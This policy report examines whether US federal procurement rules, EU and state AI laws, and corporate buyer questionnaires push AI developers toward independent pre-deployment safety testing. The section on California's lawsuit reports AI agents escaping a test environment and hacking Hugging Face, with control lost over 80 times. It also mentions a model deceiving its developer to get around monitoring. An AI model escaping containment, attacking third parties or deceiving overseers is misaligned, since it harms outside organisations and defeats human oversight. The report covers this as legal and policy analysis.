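Before an agency puts its data into a supplier's cloud service, the service usually needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An independent assessor normally checks the service against a long list of security controls, including how it encrypts data, who can log in and how the company deals with known flaws. Other agencies can then reuse the approval. For civilian agencies, FedRAMP does roughly what the Pentagon's Impact Levels do for the military.

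The FedRAMP assessment is the closest thing in federal purchasing to a required outside test, but like the Impact Levels, it rates the security of the system around a model, not the model's behavior. A developer can often avoid the assessment by offering its model through a cloud company that already has approval.

### The GSA clause in March 2026

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the draft to that "very public breakup", and parts of the draft read like a response to Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's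 discretionary policies.

GSA added that suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their models to comply. But developers often train refusals into a model, so it's unclear what a supplier was supposed to do about those. The provision could also conflict with the advice of outside safety testers, who may recommend that a model refuse more requests.

The draft banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. It required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two neutrality principles, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. On request, suppliers would have had to provide system cards or something equivalent, their bias-testing methods, and the model's known limitations. GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a developer with no outside test report wouldn't have had to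 commission one.

GSA also reserved the right to test the model at any time with its own benchmarks. It could check for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it didn't have to show the supplier the questions. If the model performed badly, the government could suspend its use until the supplier fixed the problem.

Contractors objected strongly. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that unnecessarily burdensome terms would drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. The Coalition represents those companies and has an interest in opposing such terms, but a ban on every foreign component would have been hard to obey because modern software contains components from all over the world. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later contract update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays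 Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

### What comments removed

GSA published the second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that GSA renamed the clause to focus on safeguarding the data inside language models. GSA also dropped the ban on foreign components and the rule against refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for suppliers, including an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to fix violations before the government ends a contract for cause.

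Other parts of the clause became stricter. Mondaq (2026) describes detailed neutrality duties that would have prohibited suppliers from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's duties also reached every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the supply chain. Some of those companies would have had no contract with the government.

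GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final clause on September 28. The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it while formal rulemaking continues. GSA doesn't expect to post marked-up comparisons of its revised rules and encourages readers to compare the versions with AI tools (*RGO-2026-01*, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
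|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Ban, including components | No component ban | Use American systems as far as possible; disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | Detailed duties on truthfulness and neutrality | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Documents on request | System cards, testing methods, known biases | Exemption for trade secrets | Still include testing methods for the "unbiased AI principles" |
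| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for all AI providers | Duties depend on role in the supply chain | Duties apply to those that handle government data |

The last row follows an argument from Nvidia, whose external affairs chief wrote that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship." FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes him and reports that the government kept its right to test models for safety. In response to comments, GSA removed much of what suppliers disliked, but the government's power to suspend a model became broader.

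The reaction to the neutrality change was mostly relief. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University who considered the old requirement unworkable, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which appears in the same sentence, to reject answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for political pressure, but still some.

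### What suppliers must do now

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own office work is generally exempt. Alston & Bird, another law firm, lists the government-wide contracts for which GSA intended the clause, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog from which many agencies buy. The clause doesn't cover contracts that other departments make on their own, such as the Pentagon's 2025 award to xAI.

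Most of the duties concern data. According to MeriTalk, contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-approved services, and separate it from other customers' data. They can't train models on it without permission, and they must delete it when the contract ends. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that contractors can't sell the data or use it for advertising.

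The rules also require an audit trail. If a model reasons in steps, looks up documents or acts as an agent, the system must give officials a summary of the steps it recorded. For example, an official who asks why an assistant recommended a grant should be able to see which documents it retrieved. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, which developers often can't explain either.

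Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out most of the deadlines:

| What happens | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| It plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days beforehand |
| Its supplier announces that it will retire a model | Within 5 business days |
| A change weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful | Within 7 days |
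| It learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| It discovers a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours, then daily until resolved |

The 7-day notice reported by FedScoop is the requirement most relevant to safety testing. A contractor can't report that an update weakened a model's guardrails unless someone has compared the new version with the old one. The notice therefore gives suppliers a reason to test, but an in-house test is enough.

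Contractors must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request, which may slightly discourage testing by foreign governments. If UK AISI finds a weakness and asks the developer to fix it, the developer might have to disclose the fix. The effect is probably small, because disclosure doesn't disqualify the model and few officials would object to a British request for stronger safeguards.

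The rule on foreign AI favors American systems but doesn't clearly ban Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the parameters. Models released with only their parameters don't qualify for this exception, and these probably include most of the well-known Chinese ones.

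### An untested model goes on sale

The duties that the law firms list for the final clause don't include an independent safety test before release. Neither the March draft nor OMB's neutrality memo requires one. A June 2026 executive order covers government review of models before release, but developers' participation is voluntary.

Suppose that an invented American company, Heron, has tested its capable new model only in-house. The Department of Agriculture wants an assistant to draft replies to farmers' letters and will pay $2m a year.

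1. **Bans.** The department checks for FASCSA orders, which bar certain suppliers. Heron isn't on the list, and an outside test wouldn't have helped if it were.
2. **Documents.** Heron sends its use policy, model card, user guide and an address for complaints. Having no card at all could stop the sale here. Having no outside test can't, unless the department asks for one on its own initiative.
3. **Comparing bids.** The department may give credit for outside safety tests if it announced this beforehand. Heron could lose to a better-tested rival at this point, but nothing obliges the department to ask.
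4. **Cloud security.** Heron needs FedRAMP approval or a partner that has it. Refusing all outside inspection of its servers could end the sale. Refusing to let outsiders test the model's knowledge of chemistry wouldn't.
5. **The department's own tests.** Drafting letters for an official to check probably isn't a high-impact use. If the assistant decided who got a disaster loan, the department would have to test it first. Heron would lose the sale for failing that test, not for arriving without someone else's.
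6. **The contract.** If Heron sells through a larger contractor, that contractor must use best efforts to check that Heron can handle government data. Written assurances and existing security audits can satisfy this, so the contractor doesn't need a safety report.
7. **After the sale.** The government can test the model for safety and suspend it at any time. A good outside test beforehand might have caught a fault that leads to suspension. Heron would have avoided some risk by testing, but it would already have the contract.

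Only the third step gives an agency a clear way to reject Heron for having no outside test, and even that depends on what the agency chooses to ask for. Suppose one department in ten gives credit for outside tests, and the credit decides the award in one of five such cases. Skipping outside testing then adds 2 percentage points to Heron's chance of losing the sale, an expected loss of $40,000 on a $2m order. The external testing in the earlier example cost about $43m. Heron could test for less, but it would have to sell to a great many departments before avoiding these losses covered the cost.

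### Should the agency or the supplier arrange the tests?

There are good reasons to leave testing to the buyer. An agency can test the product its staff will actually use, with its own documents and settings, and can test again whenever the supplier updates it. A test report written before release may describe a model that the supplier replaced months ago. The agency can also keep its test questions secret. A supplier that hires its own tester may pick a lenient one.

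Requiring outside tests would also raise the cost of selling to the government, and this would burden the smallest companies most. Resellers face another problem because, as Vought acknowledges, what they can tell an agency about a model depends on whether its developer cooperates.

The main weakness of agency testing is that it covers the wrong version of the model for the most dangerous risks. GSA's right to test applies to the product in use, with its safeguards on, not to the version with reduced safeguards that outside testers ask for. By the time an agency tests the product, the developer may also have released the model to everyone else. Agencies also have little reason to test for risks unrelated to their own use. The Department of Agriculture, for example, has little reason to spend its budget checking whether its letter-writing assistant could help someone outside the department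 carry out a cyberattack.

Agencies may reserve the right to test without ever using it, because testing requires staff. If twenty departments do test the same chatbot, they may repeat most of each other's work. GSA tested Grok but didn't publish its assessment, so other buyers couldn't learn from it.

Agencies should probably test accuracy, bias and fitness for the job, while suppliers of the most capable models arrange one independent test for dangerous abilities. FedRAMP already works similarly for cloud security, with one outside assessment that many agencies can reuse. CAISI could run the AI tests itself or approve private testers to do it.

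FedRAMP has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and requiring a similar process for AI models could leave agencies using old models until new ones were approved. Limiting the requirement to frontier models would spare most small suppliers, though not a company like Heron.

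## Laws that can fine developers over testing and audits

Unlike purchasing rules, fines can affect developers that sell nothing to the government. California gained the power to fine frontier developers in January 2026, and the European Commission gained it in August. New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. None of their laws imposes a fine simply for releasing a model that no outsider has tested. The EU comes closest, but its requirement for outside tests is in a code of practice that developers can decline to sign.

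### Testing, outside testing and disclosure

A developer can meet a duty to test by using its own staff, unless the law requires outside testers. A duty to disclose whether outsiders did any testing is much weaker than a duty to use them, because a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Illinois also requires an audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows the law and its own safety rules. An auditor can do that by reviewing documents, without testing the model.

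| | Developer must test | Outsiders must test | Developer must disclose whether outsiders tested | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the model poses "systemic risk" | Not under the Act; yes under its Code of Practice, with two exceptions | To the Commission | No |
| California SB 53 | As its own published framework provides | Only if its framework promises it | Yes, publicly | No |
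| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Yes, publicly | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Yes, publicly | Yearly from 2028 |

### The EU's Act and its voluntary Code

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its safety duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. According to the Act's preamble, they can use internal tests or independent external ones.

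The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is stricter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025 alongside chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

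A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could be easy to meet, since there are few qualified evaluators. A signatory that relies on either exception must justify this in its report to the Commission, but the public may never see that report.

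Developers can comply with the Act without following the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. So a developer that breaks the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, though it would have to show the Commission how else it complied.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the Commission's list, which AI for Less Suffering quotes. This is a little surprising given xAI's record, because that chapter requires outside testing. xAI objected mainly to the other parts, especially copyright. The unnamed evaluators who checked Grok 4.6 for cyber capabilities may have been part of its effort to comply. But the Code also covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a cyber evaluation does not assess those risks.

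DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers were not on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't seem to have hurt Meta so far. It could lead to a larger fine later, because the Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Meta hasn't refused all outside testing, since it has reported a test by Apollo.

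### From an information request to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the work, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The grounds for a fine are in European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The full route looks like this:

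1. The Commission asks for documents or information, such as the results of a developer's tests. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a closer look by warning that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer that ignores a request, or sends incomplete or misleading answers, can already be fined.
2. If the documents don't settle the matter, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Refusing them access to the model is a separate ground for a fine.
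3. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.
4. If it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The developer gets to reply first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If a developer has tested its new model only in-house, the Commission can ask to see the results. If the tests were thorough and the developer hands over the results, it has probably complied. If the tests were thin, the Commission can send in its own experts, and the developer risks a fine if it turns them away. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to punishing a developer for refusing an outside test. But the Commission has to ask first, and people will usually be using the model by then.

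As of late November 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have fined any developer under these rules. It has had the power to do so for less than four months, and its investigations of technology companies often take years.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500m in revenue the previous year, can be fined. DeepSeek may well fall below both thresholds.

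A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." It doesn't have to name the evaluators, so SpaceXAI's vague account of its Grok 4.6 testers might be enough to comply.

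The developer also has to follow its own framework, and can be fined up to $1m per violation if it doesn't. For example, the attorney general can sue if the framework promises an outside test before every release and the developer skips one. A developer that never promised outside tests can't be fined under this requirement for skipping them, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

The disclosure duty may affect developers more through their customers than through fines. Grossman's argument about apple sellers requires that buyers know which sellers are staying silent and that sellers don't lie. SB 53 helps meet both conditions, because it requires developers to report on their use of outside evaluators and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Buyers who care about testing can then find the answer in the developer's report.

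Earlier versions of the California law were tougher. One included yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and the maximum penalty was later cut from $10m to $1m, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a Pentagon supplier might be exempt from parts of it.

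New York copied most of this. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds and requires the same disclosure about third-party evaluators. The penalty is up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that these limits were going to be $10m and $30m. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's financial services department can write further rules. The office could perhaps use that power to ask for more detail about outside tests.

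### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

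The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text Pritzker signed, requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to have an audit done is itself a violation.

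The auditor examines the developer's compliance, not the model. For example, if a company's framework promises an outside test for biological weapons risks before each release, the auditor would ask for the tester's report and the date of the test. If there was no test, the auditor would record the failure and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework promises only internal tests, the auditor would check those, and the company could pass every year without any outsider testing its models.

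### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

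The suit isn't a clear example of SB 53 enforcement. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One reason may be that SB 53 limits penalties to $1m. Another may be that most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused none of these. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

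The complaint does accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which is similar to the conduct SB 53 punishes. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer alone. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major lab has this problem and that the company has published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

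External pre-deployment testing probably wouldn't have prevented the suit. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing experimental models, before any release, and the state objects to how badly OpenAI contained and monitored them. The case could even make developers more reluctant to use outside testers, because the complaint criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments, and outside testers ask for models without safeguards. A developer would want to be very sure of a tester's security before handing over such a model.

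### How large could a fine be?

| Law | Whom it can fine | Maximum | Start | Enforcement by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Rules August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | No known fine |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1m per violation | January 2026 | No known fine |
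| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1m, then $3m per violation | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1m, then $3m per violation | January 2027, audits January 2028 | Not yet in force |

Meta reported revenue of about $201bn for 2025. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of that, or about $6bn, which is about 140 times the $43m saved by skipping external testing in the earlier hypothetical example. If Meta saved the same amount by skipping testing, then testing would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the maximum fine by 0.7 percentage points.

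A real fine would probably be much smaller than the maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, about $600m, external testing would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points. That is doubtful, because the Act allows a developer to test its own models. The threat of a fine is more serious for a signatory that has promised outside evaluation and can't justify skipping it.

The €15m figure matters for companies with turnover below €500m, because it is more than 3% of their turnover. A developer with turnover of €100m could in theory lose 15% of it, but only if the Commission can collect the fine. A company with few assets in Europe might argue, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that European law doesn't apply to it.

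The state fines are tiny by comparison. Meta earns $1m in under three minutes. A developer that saved $43m by skipping a promised test and paid California's maximum fine for one violation would still be $42m ahead. Under the New York and Illinois limits, the fines would cancel out the saving only after 15 violations. A state could count several violations in one release, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and legal fees, but the fines alone give a large company almost no reason to test.

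### The industry's objections to audits

Technology companies have resisted mandatory audits for years. California's SB 1047 would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after the industry objected. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, left audits out of the final SB 53 but said in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

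One objection is that there aren't enough competent auditors. This is why an earlier version of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* makes the same point about Illinois, whose delay gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Delaying the requirement until there are enough auditors wouldn't work, since few firms will train them before anyone has to hire them. The first audits may still be poor.

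Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking, redact the published report and require auditors to work on its premises. These protections are strong but may go too far, because an auditor who can't copy anything will find it hard to prove a disputed finding later.

The $500m revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit. Large developers would pay for the audit and lose some staff time, but a yearly audit doesn't have to delay a release, and delay was by far the largest cost of external testing in the earlier example. Because the audit can happen after the public gets the model, it is cheaper than testing but also less useful.

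Critics also worry, reasonably, that every state will write different rules. However, New York changed its law to resemble California's, and Illinois uses the same definition of a large frontier developer. The engrossed Illinois bill would also let some federal rules replace its own if they require equivalent audits. A single national law would be simpler, and Wiener has suggested SB 53 as the model. President Trump's December 2025 order discourages state AI laws without requiring federal audits instead.

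The hardest objection to answer is that audits may check paperwork without making models safer. No settled standards exist for auditing a frontier model's safety, and a clean report could reassure people more than it should. Auditors can still catch a company that skipped a promised test, which customers usually can't. But companies write their own frameworks, so a developer that dislikes the findings can promise less the following year. Illinois could have prevented this by requiring every framework to include outside tests of the model.

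## What corporate buyers ask for

The laws on testing and audits reach only a few large developers, but a company buying an AI model can set conditions for any seller and refuse to buy if they aren't met. Most corporate buyers mainly ask what will happen to their data. Some also ask whether anyone has attacked the model to find its weaknesses, but they usually accept testing by the developer's own staff. No customer seems to have said publicly that it rejected a developer for lack of an outside safety test.

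### The security questionnaire

A large company usually starts by sending the seller a long list of security questions. Industry bodies publish standard lists so that sellers don't have to answer a different one for every customer. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance publishes one for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Sellers can use it to assess themselves and attach evidence, and buyers can use it to assess sellers. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), it has 320 questions. They go with 247 "controls", which are things a provider ought to do, such as keeping logs or protecting a model's parameters from theft.

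One control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) reads, "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." As evidence, auditors should look for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses how a company protects data, or an ISO certificate. They also check that these cover the systems on which the developer trains and runs its models. A developer can therefore pass without any outsider testing how its model responds to dangerous requests, such as questions about nerve agents.

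Under another control, auditors sample a developer's models and check that each one went through adversarial testing, privacy evaluations and bias assessments before release. In-house tests would satisfy this control, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* advise developers to hire independent assessors with AI expertise, who should use adversarial testing where it applies. Even so, most of the attacks on the Alliance's lists, such as planted instructions, poisoned training data or theft of the model, threaten the developer or its customers. The lists mention misuse of the model against other people much less often.

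Many buyers use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from Shared Assessments, a membership organization. *SIG Questionnaire*, a guide from the software vendor Rescana, describes a full version with several hundred questions and a short one for less risky suppliers, and dates the separate AI section to the 2025 edition. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* (2025) announces new references to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. *SIG 2026*, from Mitratech, a company that licenses the questionnaire, reports that AI governance is now a standard requirement. Shared Assessments sells the SIG, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of its AI questions concerns independent safety tests. ProcessUnity, which runs a rival questionnaire, scheduled eight AI controls for March 2026. One covers whether the seller logs every model version and documents the changes,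 but such records don't show that a model is safe.

Some buyers write their own forms, which can be tougher. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, sends its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) to companies that want to sell it AI tools. The questionnaire asks whether the system has "undergone red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults) and requests copies of any audits, including third-party ones. It also asks when evaluations of bias and other social risks took place and whether the evaluator was "an independent entity without financial ties" to the company that built the system.

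A buyer could discover that a developer had avoided external pre-deployment testing by asking who ran a test and when. The ACLU asks this in its form, but not about weapons or cyberattacks. The form also sets no consequence for a seller that truthfully answers "our own staff, after release".

A corporate buyer could easily ask about external safety testing by copying two items from the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0*. Developers use this form to describe their safety work under a voluntary scheme run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It has a box for "Independent third-party red teaming" and a follow-up about whether a national AI safety institute took part.

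| Form | Closest item to an outside safety test | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Yearly independent assessment | Outsiders, but mostly of security and management |
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Adversarial testing before release | Anyone |
| ACLU | Red teaming or adversarial testing | Anyone |
| ACLU | Evaluations of bias and social risks | Anyone, but the seller must reveal who |
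| OECD form, which is not for buyers | Independent third-party red teaming | Outsiders |

### Model cards and certificates

The buyer also asks for documents, usually starting with the model card. The ACLU requires sellers without one to explain why, as xAI would have had to do in the weeks between the release of Grok 4 and its card. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends requesting a "transparency pack" with training data sources and benchmark results. It considers a seller's failure to explain how its system works a warning sign. It also tells buyers to insist on evidence of independent audits and to ask for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and data inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a list that its coding model came from Moonshot AI.

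In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, TAIRC points out that a government agency can receive extensive documentation that still lacks what it needs, and the same applies to companies. A model card describes a model, but the buyer gets that model with added instructions, filters and search tools, each of which can change how the model behaves.

Certificates save the seller a lot of work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organization should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, and correct problems. An outside body audits the organization, issues the certificate, and returns regularly to check. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

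For an ISO 42001 certificate, outsiders review the organization's procedures, as in the Illinois audits, but don't test its models. A developer could assess its model for biological risks with a weak in-house test, document the result properly, and keep its certificate.

Certificates are still a better investment than safety tests for a developer that only wants to satisfy buyers. According to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* page, the SIG maps directly to ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified seller already has much of the evidence it needs to answer the questionnaire. One certificate also covers several releases and doesn't have to delay any of them.

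### The buyer's trial and the contract

A careful buyer tries the product before signing. ISACA recommends testing it on the buyer's own examples, including errors and unusual cases, and trying to make it fail. An insurer might give an assistant a claim form with contradictory dates and see whether it flags the contradiction. This is probably the most useful test for the buyer, because it measures how well the product does the job it will be used for. TAIRC points out that an independent test isn't automatically better, since outsiders can also choose unrepresentative questions or the wrong measure.

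An insurer, like a government agency, has little reason to test for dangers outside its own use of an AI system, such as whether a claims assistant could design a virus.

The contract then sets out what the seller has promised. Buyers ask for limits on the use of their data, deadlines for reporting incidents, and the right to audit. ISACA also suggests a clause that reopens negotiations if the risks or the regulations change. A model can change under the same product name, so TAIRC wants the agreement to specify which changes require new tests. The ACLU asks sellers whether it can request further bias or safety evaluations, and how long they would take.

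A big bank can often negotiate such terms, while a dental practice that pays by credit card accepts the ones on the developer's website. Because the developer releases much the same model to all its customers, large buyers could in principle demand outside tests on behalf of small ones, but they would be paying for a benefit that their competitors get free.

### Banks, hospitals and insurers

Regulated companies have more to check. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have their models, including those bought from vendors, validated by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in the result. The validators could be the bank's own staff, so the guidance never required an outside test from the developer. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required financial firms to include inspection and audit rights in their contracts for critical technology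 services.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries, has been consulting on how financial firms should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* agrees with the Board's list of risks, which includes unreliable models, weak explanations, cyberattacks, and too many firms depending on the same supplier. These risks threaten the firm, its customers or the financial system. Cyberattacks are the main risk on the list that outside testers also look for.

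American hospitals need a signed privacy agreement before a vendor can handle patient records for them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and an industry coalition published AI guidance that encourages hospitals to find out how a vendor tested its tool and to check that the tool works on their own patients. For a hospital, a model that misses sepsis in older women is a much more immediate concern than one that helps a terrorist.

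Insurers that buy AI follow a model bulletin that American state insurance regulators adopted in 2023, which suggests audit rights over AI suppliers. Some insurers now also cover losses caused by AI, which gives them a direct interest in whether the product fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents and has its own standard, AIUC-1, which calls for third-party tests of an agent's resistance to attack and of harmful or false answers. This creates demand for outside testing of finished products such as customer service agents, but it does not require anyone to examine a frontier model before its release.

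### What buyers say decides a purchase

The most independent survey available covers universities, so it is only a rough guide to companies. EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for university technology staff, polled its members on May 12–14, 2025 and received 270 responses. It asked which factors their institutions review when buying AI. The most common answers were data security and legal compliance, at 86% each, and 77% chose the use of their data to train models. Algorithmic bias came last, at 30%.

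Only 49% of respondents worked at an institution whose purchasing process accounted for AI. Of those with such a process, 36% reviewed a product again after buying it. The buyers' main difficulties were keeping up with rapid product changes (45%) and weak internal rules on AI (40%). EDUCAUSE also has a standard vendor questionnaire with an AI section, but one respondent complained that "vendors haven't started utilizing" it. If institutions can't get vendors to complete a standard questionnaire, they are in a poor position to ask for a special safety test.

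Most surveys of corporate AI buyers come from investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz interviewed 100 chief information officers in 2025. It reported that they used public benchmarks to narrow their options, then relied on their own tests and their programmers' opinions, and that security and cost had become more important to them. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders the same year and found that only 11% had switched model suppliers in the previous year. It attributed most switching to performance. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Menlo in Anthropic, so both have reasons to flatter those companies, but neither has an obvious reason to hide demand for outside safety tests.

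Companies that sell compliance software often claim that missing certificates block deals. The claim is plausible for security certificates, which large buyers do ask for, but it doesn't show that missing safety tests also block deals.

The hypothetical developer described earlier had $500m of business with customers and faced a $43m bill for outside testing. If keeping those customers were its only reason to test, testing would be worth the money only if it prevented the loss of about 9% of that business. Nothing in these surveys suggests an effect that large.

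### Looking for a refusal

Some companies have refused AI products over data security concerns that an outside test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have resolved. Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after employees pasted in confidential source code. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the security company Netskope said about half of its customers were blocking the service entirely. Executives at Netskope and a rival firm cited fears that data would reach the Chinese government.

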